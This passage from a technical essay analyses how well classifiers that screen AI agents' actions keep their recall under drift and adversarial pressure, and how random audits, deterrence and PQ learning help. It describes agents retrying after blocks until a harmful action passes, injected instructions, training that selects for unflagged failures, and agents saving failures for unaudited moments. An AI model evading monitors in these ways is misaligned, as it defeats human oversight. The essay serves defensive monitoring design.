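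The ordinary threshold's good average is not reassuring, because the random mixes averaged out to roughly the calibration mix, and a company faces one mix at a time. The calibration data also contained both kinds of question, which made the new method's task easier. Wang and colleagues prove guarantees for related methods that use a classifier to identify the groups, but they support the new method only with experiments. In tests on images, they also tried calibrating for the hardest group. That met the target for every mix but overshot it badly, which in triage would mean many unnecessary reviews.

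### Weighting the old failures

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a more formal way to weight old examples. An example with features *x* gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*),

where *p* and *q* are the old and new densities of the features. Under covariate drift, an output with features *x* is as likely to fail as before, so the density of failures changes in proportion to *w*(*x*) too. The company can therefore estimate the weights from unlabelled outputs. It then sets the threshold so that failures with 95% of the total weight score at or above it, with a small correction for the next failure.

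In the mix example, each of the five old refund failures would get a weight of 8 and each of the 95 password failures a weight of 0.63. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 28 equally weighted failures, because the five refund failures would have 40% of the total weight. If a new tool causes failures unlike any in the old sample, reweighting that sample cannot represent them.

The weights are also hard to estimate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests the method on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones, using each classifier's internal representation of the prompt. These representations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, but there were only a few hundred prompts. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated old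 from new perfectly and gave every old prompt the minimum weight.

Equal weights have the same effect as no weights. The method should also produce them when nothing has changed, so an operator could mistake the collapse for a sign that there has been no drift. On paraphrased prompts, the method raised the coverage of Llama Guard 3, one of the three classifiers, only from 17.5% to 19%, against a target of 90%. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set of labels the method allows.

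In a test with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety rules, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for another classifier, ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights for both classifiers collapsed again. The coverage figures are only a rough guide, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, which is more than covariate drift. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the weights directly and did better than earlier methods on high-dimensional data, but it also assumes covariate drift.

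### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the kind of drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the method's tolerance for errors after every outcome. Applied to recall, the rule is

*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*) + γ × (α − err(*t*)),

where *t* counts failures, *a*(*t*) is the miss rate used to set the current threshold, α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. The error term is 1 if the screener missed failure *t* and 0 if it caught it. A miss lowers the threshold and a catch raises it slightly. With a target of 5%, 19 catches cancel one miss.

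Gibbs and Candès prove that, after *T* outcomes, the average error differs from α by at most

(max{*a*(1), 1 − *a*(1)} + γ) / (*T* × γ).

If *a*(*t*) falls below zero, the screener sends everything to review and can't miss anything, so *a*(*t*) rises again. If it rises above one, the screener passes everything, and the next miss brings it down. These corrections keep *a*(*t*) from moving far outside the range from 0 to 1, which proves that the misses must average out close to α.

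In tests on stock-price volatility, the method kept its coverage near the 90% target, even for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Every forecast in those tests could be checked against the next day's price, but in triage the company doesn't learn about most misses. If it used only its ordinary reviews, it would see 95 catches and no misses on the first day. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the tolerated miss rate would rise from 5% to about 7.4% that day, and it would keep rising.

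Random reviews avoid this bias but find only one failure a day. At the same step size, the formula guarantees an average within five percentage points of the target only after about 3,800 failures, which would take more than ten years to find. Even if the company learned about all 100 daily failures, reaching 3,800 would take over five weeks, and recall could be poor for part of that time.

Kotte tested adaptive conformal inference on language models, with a limit on the error rate among released outputs. Under gradual drift, it reduced the share of settings that broke the limit from 60% to 4%. In 16 further tests, Kotte calibrated on one dataset and then switched to another, with a 10% limit. A fixed threshold broke the limit in 14 of them, and so did the adaptive method at each of seven step sizes. The models had error rates of 40% to 84% on the new datasets, so any method would have had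 to hold back many outputs to stay within the limit.

A monitor that received the correct label for every output, including those it held back, stayed within the limit in all 16. Kotte proves that no system can guarantee this under arbitrary drift using only the labels of the outputs it releases, unless it releases nothing. But a company that can quickly get a label for every output rarely needs a screener.

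*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that few online conformal methods work with partial labels. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to triage with audits. Its method receives no feedback on whether the predictions it releases were right, and gets labels only for a random sample of other cases. The paper gives safety monitoring of language models as an example. Over *T* cases, the method uses labels for a share *T*^(−1/3), and its expected coverage falls short of a chosen level by an amount of the same order.

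For a month of 3 million actions, this means about 690 labels a day, which the company's 1,000 audits could supply. But the guarantee applies to all actions together, not to failures alone. Since only 0.1% of actions are failures and the shortfall could be around 0.7 percentage points, ignoring constants, the screener could miss every failure and still meet the guarantee.

### Alarms on the score distribution

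An alarm that uses only the classifier's scores needs no labels and can react quickly. Leong's alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and goes off when the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between them is too large.

Leong ran it 800 times, with four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, mostly harmful. The alarm went off in every run. Leong counted 86.8% of runs as valid detections. In the rest, the alarm came too early or also went off in a matching run without a shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts, or 35 seconds at 100,000 actions a day.

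The test was easy in one respect, because nearly every prompt after the change was of the new kind. In a simulation with smaller changes, the KS alarm detected the shift reliably only when at least 20% of the prompts were new. Two methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a shift when 4% were new, after about 900 prompts. In the running example, 4% is 4,000 actions a day, 40 times the 100 failures. All of those failures could therefore drop from high scores to low ones, probably without setting off any of these alarms.

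Such an alarm is more useful for detecting changes that affect most outputs, such as a new model. Even then, it doesn't show whether recall has changed. In Leong's test, an alarm might have gone off only because harmful prompts had started to arrive and the classifier was correctly giving them high scores.

False alarms are also a problem at this scale. They occurred in 2% to 9.5% of Leong's 500-prompt control runs, depending on the classifier. If the same rates held for every 500 actions, the company would get between 4 and 19 false alarms a day. When Leong used harmless prompts from a wider range of sources, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the classifier on that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

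Audits are much slower, but they detect misses directly. If recall fell from 95% to 83% in the running example, misses would rise from 5 to 17 a day. The chance of finding at least four misses in 30 days of audits would rise from 7% to about 78%. The company should compare the number of misses found with the number of flagged failures, since higher prevalence would raise both. It can also watch the scores of the failures reviewers find. If more failures score just above the threshold, more are probably falling below it.

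### Certification time and the pace of releases

A certificate of 95% recall takes at least two months at 1,000 random reviews a day. If the company replaces the agents' model sooner, the certificate describes a system that is no longer in use. This table shows what it could certify before each replacement, assuming that the screener misses none of the failures in the sample:

| Model replaced after | Failures in the sample by then | Highest recall it could certify | Days with a 95% certificate |
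|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 14 | 80.7% | 0 |
| 30 days | 30 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 60 days | 60 | 95.1% | 1 |
| 90 days | 90 | 96.7% | 31 |
| 180 days | 180 | 98.3% | 121 |

Even a model used for three months would have a valid certificate for only a third of that time. These are best cases, since even a good screener often misses at least one failure in such a sample. New tools, new tasks and changes to the agents' instructions can also invalidate the certificate, even if the model stays the same.

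The company could certify the screener on the new model before relying on it. For example, it could give the new model 1,000 actions a day and review all of them, while the old model does the rest of the work. Certification would still take two months and use all the reviews set aside for audits, but none of the new model's actions would go unreviewed in that time. If the company used all 5,000 daily reviews for the trial, it would take 12 days, but no reviewers would be left for the old model's flagged actions.

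Better agents make certification slower. If a new model fails half as often, the same number of reviews finds half as many failures, and collecting 59 takes four months. The company could settle for certifying 90% recall, which needs only 29 failures and would take about two months with the better model.

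## When failures are chosen to pass the screener

A certificate covers only failures that occurred regardless of how the screener would score them, so it can be up to date and still give no protection against failures chosen to pass the screener.

### Average and worst-case recall

In the notation used for drift, *F* is the set of outputs that the screener flags, and the certificate is a lower bound on *P*(*F*), the average recall on ordinary failures. An adversary draws failures from a different distribution, *Q*, which can lie entirely outside *F*. Recall on the adversary's failures is then *Q*(*F*) = 0, whether *P*(*F*) is 50% or 99.9%. To achieve this, the adversary needs to find only one failure that the screener misses and that still does the intended harm.

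*Worst-case recall* is the lowest probability with which the screener flags any failure that the adversary can reach. A screener with a fixed threshold always makes the same decision on a given output, so worst-case recall is zero if any reachable failure passes and 100% if none does. No realistic sample can establish that every reachable failure would be flagged. Even a sample of 2,995 failures without a miss certifies a recall of only 99.9%, so one failure in 1,000 could still pass. The total variation bound on drift doesn't help either, because the distance between *P* and *Q* is at least as large as the old recall, which reduces the bound to zero.

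In the earlier example of an attacker who copies a known miss, the screener caught none of the 100 copies, so the day's recall fell from 95% to 47.5%. A better screener would have helped only by making the miss harder to find. If the company cuts its miss rate from 5% to 2.5%, an attacker who tries failures at random needs an average of 40 tries to find a miss instead of 20.

### Attackers, retries and training

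Outsiders can attack an agent by planting instructions in a web page, email or file that it will read. They choose what harm to aim for, and can drop approaches that fail and reuse one that works. If they can use the same product themselves, they can learn which attacks pass the screener without accessing the company's systems.

An agent can produce the same effect without an attacker. When the screener blocks an action, many agents look for another way to finish the task. If an agent pursuing a harmful goal keeps trying until one version passes, the version that takes effect is always one the screener missed. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the screener exists, as long as it treats a refusal like any other error message.

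Training can also select for failures the screener misses. If developers penalise a model for flagged actions, the model learns to avoid whatever the screener flags, which may not be the same as what is harmful. Choosing between model versions by their flag rate has a similar effect, as does generating several drafts and using the first that passes.

Suppose training cuts the flagged failures in the running example from 95 a day to 10. If the five daily misses stay the same, recall drops to 67%, but the company is much better off. If 20 of the 85 failures that disappeared come back in a form that the screener passes, there are 25 misses a day and recall is 29%. Reviewers see 10 failures a day in both cases. Only the audits reveal the difference, because they find a miss about every 19 days in the first case and about every four days in the second.

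### How retries add up

If each try has a probability *q* of passing and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries passes is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If the screener misses 5% of failures, an agent that can retry without penalty has a 51% chance of getting a failure past it within 14 tries and a 90% chance within 45. The chance is 14% if the agent is limited to three tries, and 5% if it is stopped at the first flag.

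Real tries are rarely independent. The table shows four cases, all with a 5% chance of passing on the first try:

| How the tries are related | 3 tries | 14 tries | 45 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent repeats the same action | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half of all goals can never pass, the rest pass 10% of the time | 14% | 39% | 50% |
| Independent | 14% | 51% | 90% |
| One version in 20 passes, and the agent never repeats a version | 15% | 70% | 100% |

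Retries help the agent less than the formula predicts when some goals are much easier to detect than others, because a goal that has failed several times is probably easy to detect. They help more than predicted when the agent avoids what has already failed. If the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each refusal, the agent has an 82% chance of passing at least once in 14 tries.

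Claude Code, for example, hands control to the user after three blocks in a row. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions, at least one of three independent tries would get through 43% of the time. That figure applies only to an agent that keeps pursuing the harmful result, and many retries switch to a harmless route.

A screener can have high recall on single actions and still let every harmful goal through. If it misses 5% of harmful attempts, independently each time, an agent that retries until one passes will make 20 attempts per goal on average. The screener catches 19 of them, so its recall is still 95%, but it doesn't stop any of the goals. A company whose agents can retry should therefore also measure recall by goal, counting a goal as caught only if no attempt at it passes.

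### Adversarial classification as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They pointed out that methods for handling drift don't solve the problem of handling an adversary, because they assume that the data can change over time but not in response to the classifier.

In this model, the adversary knows everything about the filter, including its learned probabilities, and assumes that the filter does not account for attacks. Each change to an email has a cost. The adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that would get the email through and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered email is worth. Otherwise, it sends the email unchanged.

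The filter's best reply uses the same knowledge. When an email *x*′ arrives, the filter has to consider every spam message that the adversary would have turned into *x*′:

P(*x*′ after changes | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over all *x* that the adversary would change into *x*′.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, using naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from individual words. The adversary's budget allowed 20 changed words or 200 added characters. The table gives the share of spam caught when blocking a legitimate email is ten times as bad as letting spam through:

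| What the adversary can do | Standard filter | Filter that expects the changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 80% | |
| Add words | 0% | 81% |
| Add characters | 1% | 80% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 15% | 66% |

The standard filter went from catching 387 spam emails to catching none, though the underlying spam had not changed. Its earlier recall of 80% did not predict this drop.

The recovery in the last column is less reassuring than it looks, because the filter was built with exact knowledge of the adversary's costs and method, and the adversary didn't respond to the new filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding version, the filter's results never settled and instead alternated between two levels. Words that helped spam through in one round became suspicious in the next, so the adversary dropped them, which made them useful again.

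Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an adversary has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and they study attackers who first have to learn about it. They show that attackers can do this efficiently for linear classifiers, so a company can't count on an attacker's initial ignorance.

### Strategic classification and the cost of a change

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models people who change their own features to get a better decision. A "jury" publishes a classifier, and a "contestant" who knows the classifier can change an input *x* into *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a contestant who would be rejected will change the input if acceptance can be reached at a cost below 2. In triage, acceptance means passing without review.

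Their main positive result is for *separable* costs, which have the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

Here the jury can learn a classifier whose accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable against such contestants. It does this by raising the passing threshold by as much as contestants would be willing to raise their scores to pass. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that predicts success from the number of books in a family's home. If admission is worth the price of 50 books to a family and the school wants families who really own more than 100, it should require 150. Families who own between 100 and 150 books will then have to buy more to get in, even though the school wants them.

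Without assumptions about how hard it is to change one input into another, even getting close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known for it. That accuracy may also be poor. If an attacker can disguise every failure as some harmless action, and gains enough to justify the effort, the only screener that catches the failures is one that flags everything. A feature protects against an adversary only as far as it is hard to change. Failure history and file types predict ordinary failures well, but an agent may be able to change them with no effort.

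Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set by hand a value for how hard each of 15 features is to change, then gave their algorithm somewhat wrong values. It still outperformed a standard classifier, even with only a small amount of gaming. This is encouraging for a company that can only guess how hard those changes are for an attacker, although the test used simulated attackers who behaved as the model assumes.

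They also argue against relying on secrecy, because details of a classifier can leak and outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. An agent that retries after each refusal collects such information as part of its normal work.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, make no assumption about what individuals know or can afford. They assume only that the classifier's settings θ determine the distribution of the data, *D*(θ), and that a small change in θ has a limited effect on it:

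distance between *D*(θ) and *D*(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

Strategic classification is a special case in which *D*(θ) comes from people's best responses.

People usually respond to changing data by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues show when this converges to a stable classifier. Suppose the training loss is bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least γ, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the settings or the data change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most ε × β/γ. If that factor is 0.5, five rounds remove about 97% of the distance. If ε is at least γ/β, or if the loss lacks either property, retraining may never converge.

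Suppose failures can take two forms, and the reviewers have time for only one of them. Each week the company retrains the screener on last week's failures and flags the form they took, so this week's failures are chosen to take the other. Every new screener has a recall of 100% on the failures it was trained on and zero on the next ones. Flagging half of each form at random would catch 50% of failures every week. Dritsoula (2017) notes that most of the security games studied in the related theory have a single equilibrium, in which the players randomise.

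The limited-response assumption is plausible for a large population of loan applicants who each adjust a little, but much less so for one attacker who moves every attempt to a new route as soon as the company closes the old one. This is because a small change to the screener can make all the attacker's failures move at once.

Convergence also doesn't mean high recall. A classifier is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a stable classifier is close to the best possible one, but even the best possible one may miss many failures.

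### Decay in malware, intrusion and fraud detection

Malware detection has the most data on screeners whose targets adapt, and, like triage of AI outputs, it has too few reviewers. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps are submitted to Google's app store each day, while an average company can review 80 by hand. It also says that malware adapts to look more like harmless software.

Results depend heavily on whether a classifier is trained on earlier data and tested on later data. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Drebin scored 0.85 when apps were split at random between training and testing, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from later years. A deep-learning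 version fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

Random train-test splits overstate a detector's accuracy because malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training data, while a deployed detector also has to classify programs from families that didn't exist when it was trained.

The decay can continue for years. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of model on Android apps from 2013. Using features read from the apps' files, the models had F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.39 to 0.44 on apps from 2016–17 and 0.28 to 0.36 on apps from 2018–25. Their ability to rank malicious apps above harmless ones declined much less, which suggests that thresholds set on old data caused part of the fall in F1.

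Regular updates helped a great deal. One method that retrained every month on 400 newly labelled apps scored 0.96, 0.87 and 0.71 in the same three periods. The company in the running example finds only one or two misses in its 30,000 monthly audits, so it would have far fewer examples of what gets past its screener.

Adaptation by malware writers explains only part of these results. Kamol and colleagues found that as Android and its programming tools developed, harmless apps changed more than malware did. None of these time-ordered tests separates ordinary drift from deliberate evasion.

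In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of evasion. Their classifier caught 94.5% of malware in the 12 weeks after its training period, at a false positive rate of 1%, so three months of drift did little to hurt detection. They then collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first and later recognised. These files came from the same 64 weeks as the rest of the data, so age alone can't explain why they were hard to detect.

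On those files, mixed with harmless ones, the classifier's precision-recall score was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. On malware from 75 families absent from its training data, the score was 0.90. Malicious files made up about 2% of the first mix and 0.9% of the second. The score tends to fall when malicious files are rarer, so the comparison probably understates the gap. The malicious files in the first mix had got past other products, not this classifier, but were still much harder for it to detect.

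Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't imply resistance to others. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of network intrusions, training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic. The table compares their results on known attacks, on small deliberate changes and on types of attack left out of training:

| Detector | Known attacks caught | Robustness to small changes | New types caught |
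|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 99.5% | 98.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 99.8% | 98.2% | 37.2% |
| Neural network | 96.2% | 80.3% | 18.2% |

XGBoost was the best of the three on known attacks, but it missed almost two thirds of new ones. An operator who tested it only with altered versions of known attacks would have had no warning.

Other recent malware studies also found that detectors performed worse on newer data. *Moirae* (2026) tested Android detectors trained on apps from 2011–16, and one detector's accuracy fell from 92.5% on 2017 apps to 61.5% on 2021 apps. The paper's own detector, which runs each app and observes its behaviour, was still about 91% accurate on the 2021 apps. But its recall was down to about 77%, because some malicious behaviour didn't occur during the test run. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors of the web addresses that some malware generates to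 contact its operators. Models trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but deteriorated rapidly within one or two years.

The evidence on fraud is harder to interpret. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of a fraud model that wasn't retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retraining slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), average precision dropped from 0.925 to 0.537 on later transactions. Fraud became rarer in both data sets, which lowers these scores even if the model detects the same share of it. In the second data set, the chance that the model ranked a random fraudulent case above a random legitimate one also fell, from 98% to 85%. Prevalence doesn't affect that measure, so the model had become worse at recognising fraud.

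### If most failures are accidents

Most failures of AI agents today are probably accidents, and an operator could reasonably object that average recall is then the number that matters. The overeager actions that Anthropic collected, for example, came from an agent trying to help. If a share *a* of all failures is adversarial and the screener misses all of those, then

overall recall = (1 − *a*) × recall on accidents.

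If a screener catches 95% of accidental failures and no adversarial ones, its overall recall is 94% when 1% of failures are adversarial and 85.5% when 10% are. In both cases, a company that ignored accidents to concentrate on attackers would neglect most of its failures.

However, counting all failures equally favours this argument. Someone who tries to get past a screener will usually be aiming for something valuable. If one of the 100 daily failures is adversarial and does 100 times as much harm as each of the others, a screener that misses it but catches 95% of the accidents has a harm-weighted recall of 47%.

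The share of adversarial failures can also change much faster than that of any ordinary kind. An attacker who finds a failure that the screener misses can use it a thousand times the same day, while the company needs at least two months of random reviews to certify a recall of 95%. A low share last month is therefore weak evidence that the share will be low next month, especially if the agents have recently gained access to something worth stealing.

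Accidental failures also stop being independent of the screener if the agent can retry. Suppose each of the 100 daily failures starts as an honest mistake about what the user wants, and the agent gets three independent tries at it. About 14 of the mistakes will take effect each day instead of five, even though the agent isn't trying to evade the screener. A certificate based on first tries would still put recall at 95%, when the screener stops only 86% of the mistakes.

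## Protection that survives adversarial failures

A guarantee holds against an adversary only if it doesn't depend on new failures resembling old ones. Random audits give the simplest guarantee of this kind, because they select outputs without using the screener's score.

### The audit floor

Suppose the company audits each passed action with probability *q*, and a reviewer recognises a failure with probability *d*. It then catches every failure with probability at least

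*q* × *d*,

whoever chose the failure and however low it scored. In the running example *q* is 1/96, or about 1%, so with perfect reviewers the worst-case recall rises from zero to 1%.

The audits are little help against an attacker who needs only one success, who still has a 99% chance of succeeding. They help much more against an attacker who copies a failure the classifier is known to miss. If *q* is the chance that an output is audited and *d* is the chance that reviewers recognise a failure, the chance that the audits find at least one of *n* copies is 1 − (1 − *q* × *d*)^*n*. This is 65% for 100 copies and nearly 100% for 1,000. A 95% chance takes about 290 copies, or about 360 if reviewers recognise only 80% of failures.

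The adversary can also lower *d* by choosing failures that reviewers find hard to recognise. A detection rate measured on ordinary failures may therefore be too high to use in the formula.

The company has to set *q* to the lowest audit rate that applies to any passed action. Moving 800 of the 1,000 audits to actions just below the threshold, as in the earlier comparison, leaves one audit per 400 actions in the lower band, and an adversary would aim for that band. The table assumes perfect reviewers.

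| Lowest audit rate | Audits a day | Misses needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 400 (800 audits moved near the threshold) | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 96 (equal rates) | 1,000 | 290 |
| 1 in 10 (equal rates) | 9,600 | 29 |

The company should draw the sample only after the agent has committed to its action. If it audits every 96th action, or only during office hours, an agent that notices the pattern can save its failures for actions nobody will check, and the guaranteed chance of catching those failures is zero. Drawing a random number takes almost no time, so the company can briefly hold every action, release the ones it didn't pick and keep the rest waiting for review. A reviewer should read a selected action even if the agent notices the delay and withdraws it.

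If actions selected for audit take effect before review, the audit can detect harm but not prevent it, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Faster review also limits the damage from repeated attacks. If reviewers read each audit immediately and the company blocks the attack as soon as they find one copy, an average of 95 others get through beforehand. If they read the audits the next morning, all 1,000 copies may have taken effect by then.

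### Deterrence

An audit that comes too late to prevent harm can still discourage it. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study applicants who may lie to get a larger payment. Lying doesn't pay if

audit probability × penalty ≥ gain from lying.

At an audit rate of 1 in 96, the penalty has to be 96 times the gain. Das and colleagues mention Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover for unlicensed exports. With a penalty of ten times the gain, the company would have to audit 10% of passed actions, or 9,600 a day, almost twice its total review capacity.

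Their near-optimal policies audit a claim more often when its reward is larger relative to its penalty, so that no lie is much more attractive than the others. For an AI company, this would mean auditing payments and password use more often, even when those actions have low scores. They also prove that adjusting audit rates to the day's claims brings no advantage. But the proof assumes that no single applicant can affect the overall mix of claims, and one attacker could easily produce a large share of an agent's unusual actions.

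Penalties also have drawbacks. *Audit Games* (2013) gives the example of a hospital where high fines for violations create a bad working environment and reduce productivity. An outside attacker may also have little to lose, since a company can close an account but often can't stop the attacker from opening another. Developers can set penalties more freely when they train a model. If they penalise each audited failure 96 times as heavily, the expected penalty is the same as if they had found and penalised every failure. But the signal would be noisy and would reward failures that reviewers don't recognise.

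*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and a violator who can count the inspections as they happen. A successful violator keeps the reward even if the inspector catches a later violation. Suppose there is one inspection for ten periods, one intended violation, and a penalty equal to the reward. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/11 and raise the probability each period until the inspection takes place. The violator still expects to gain 82% of the reward. With a penalty of ten times the reward, this falls to 45%.

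The best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so a company can use them without knowing how many it has missed. Von Stengel also shows that if the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain.

Once they run out, nothing prevents a violation. A company with a fixed daily quota of 1,000 audits has the same problem if an agent can tell in the afternoon that the quota has been used up. Using a separate random draw to decide whether to audit each action avoids this. The daily number of audits would then vary, with a standard deviation of about 31, which reviewers can easily handle.

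### PQ learning

A company can instead pass only the outputs whose labels its training data clearly determine, and review the rest. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee called *PQ learning*.

Here *P* is the distribution of all the outputs in the training data and *Q* is the distribution of all new outputs, which can be anything. The learner gets labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled examples from *Q*. It produces a classifier *h* and a set *S* of outputs that it is willing to classify. Everything outside *S* goes to review. If *f* is the correct rule, the two quantities to limit are

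rejection rate on *P* = P(*x* is outside *S*), for *x* drawn from *P*,

error rate on *Q* = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *x* is in *S*), for *x* drawn from *Q*.

A method PQ-learns if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two add up to at most ε. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains *h* to make as few errors as possible on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with *h* on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new outputs.
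3. It sends every output on which the two disagree to review, and repeats step 2 until it finds no such classifier.

The correct rule *f* also agrees with *h* on the training examples. If *h* were wrong about many of the remaining outputs, step 2 could have picked *f*, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also sends few ordinary outputs to review, because it never rejects a training example and new ordinary outputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

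The main theorem uses the *VC dimension* *v* of the type of classifier, which is the largest number of points that such classifiers can label in every possible way. With *n* labelled and *n* unlabelled examples, the rejection rate on *P* is at most ε\* and the error rate on *Q* at most 2ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8*v* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for an adversary who knows the training data, *h* and the algorithm. The adversary has to choose the new outputs before the learner chooses *S*, just as the agent has to commit to an action before the company draws its audits. The company must either hold outputs until it has a whole batch or release them first and check them afterwards.

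In one experiment with handwritten letters, the team found examples that the classifier got wrong and added many copies of them to the new data. A method that chooses *S* in advance can't respond to this, but a version of Rejectron could, and most of the examples it rejected were adversarial.

The theorem gives much weaker protection when failures are rare. A linear classifier with ten features has a VC dimension of 11, and bringing ε\* down to 5% takes about 490,000 labelled examples, or 98 days of the company's full review capacity. The error rate on new outputs could still be 10%, or 10,000 actions a day, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that needs only 100 failures. Rejectron can reduce the errors by rejecting more outputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some types of classifier, no method can make the sum of the error and rejection rates shrink faster than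 √(*v*/*n*).

The theorem also requires *f* to belong to the chosen type of classifier and to stay the same after training. A new refund policy would break the second condition. If the best available rule gets a share η of outputs wrong, the combined rate of errors and rejections can't in general be smaller than the order of √η. When η is 1%, that is about 10%, ignoring constants.

And PQ learning doesn't limit the number of new outputs that go to review. The only general bound is

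rejection rate on *Q* ≤ rejection rate on *P* + TV(*P*, *Q*),

and an adversary can make the distance as large as it likes. By causing the agents to take 10,000 strange but harmless actions a day, an attacker could fill the review queue twice over. The company would then have to let some unfamiliar actions through, which ends the guarantee, or block them until somebody has time, which stops legitimate work. Limits on how many reviews one account can cause would help, as long as the attacker can't easily open more accounts.

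### Testable learning with distribution shift

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow the learner to reject a whole batch of new outputs instead of single ones. Their definition has two conditions, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts the batch, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the new distribution.
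- *Completeness*: if the new outputs have the same distribution as the training outputs, the learner accepts.

The general method checks that the average of every product of up to *k* features in the new batch is close to its average under the training distribution. If all the averages are close, the learner fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. By the main theorem, this works if there are two polynomials of degree *k*, one never above the correct rule and one never below it, with a small average squared gap on the training distribution. With *m* features, the method takes *m*^*k* steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

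The guarantee needs no assumption about the new outputs, but the efficient algorithms assume a simple training distribution, such as a Gaussian. Records of agent actions, which contain tool names and file paths, do not resemble such a distribution. Even with a simple distribution, some rules are hard to learn with this guarantee. These include rules where adding a warning sign never changes an output's classification from unsafe to safe, a natural condition for a screener. Klivans and colleagues prove that testable learning of such rules takes time exponential in the number of features, while ordinary learning is considerably faster.

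Rejecting a batch would also force the company to review all 100,000 actions or stop the agents, and an attacker might trigger a rejection with a few odd outputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) points out that earlier algorithms could reject a batch over a tiny shift, and presents algorithms that tolerate shifts of about the size of the allowed error.

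Goel and colleagues also gave the first efficient algorithms for PQ learning, again for simple training distributions. They are efficient in a technical sense, but for linear classifiers with imperfect labels, the running time is the number of features raised to a power of about 1/ε⁴, which is about 10,000 when the error ε is 10%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the running time for several kinds of rule, including long lists of alternative conditions. Its method repeatedly removes regions that contain far more new outputs than expected from the training data, but it still needs a well-behaved training distribution.

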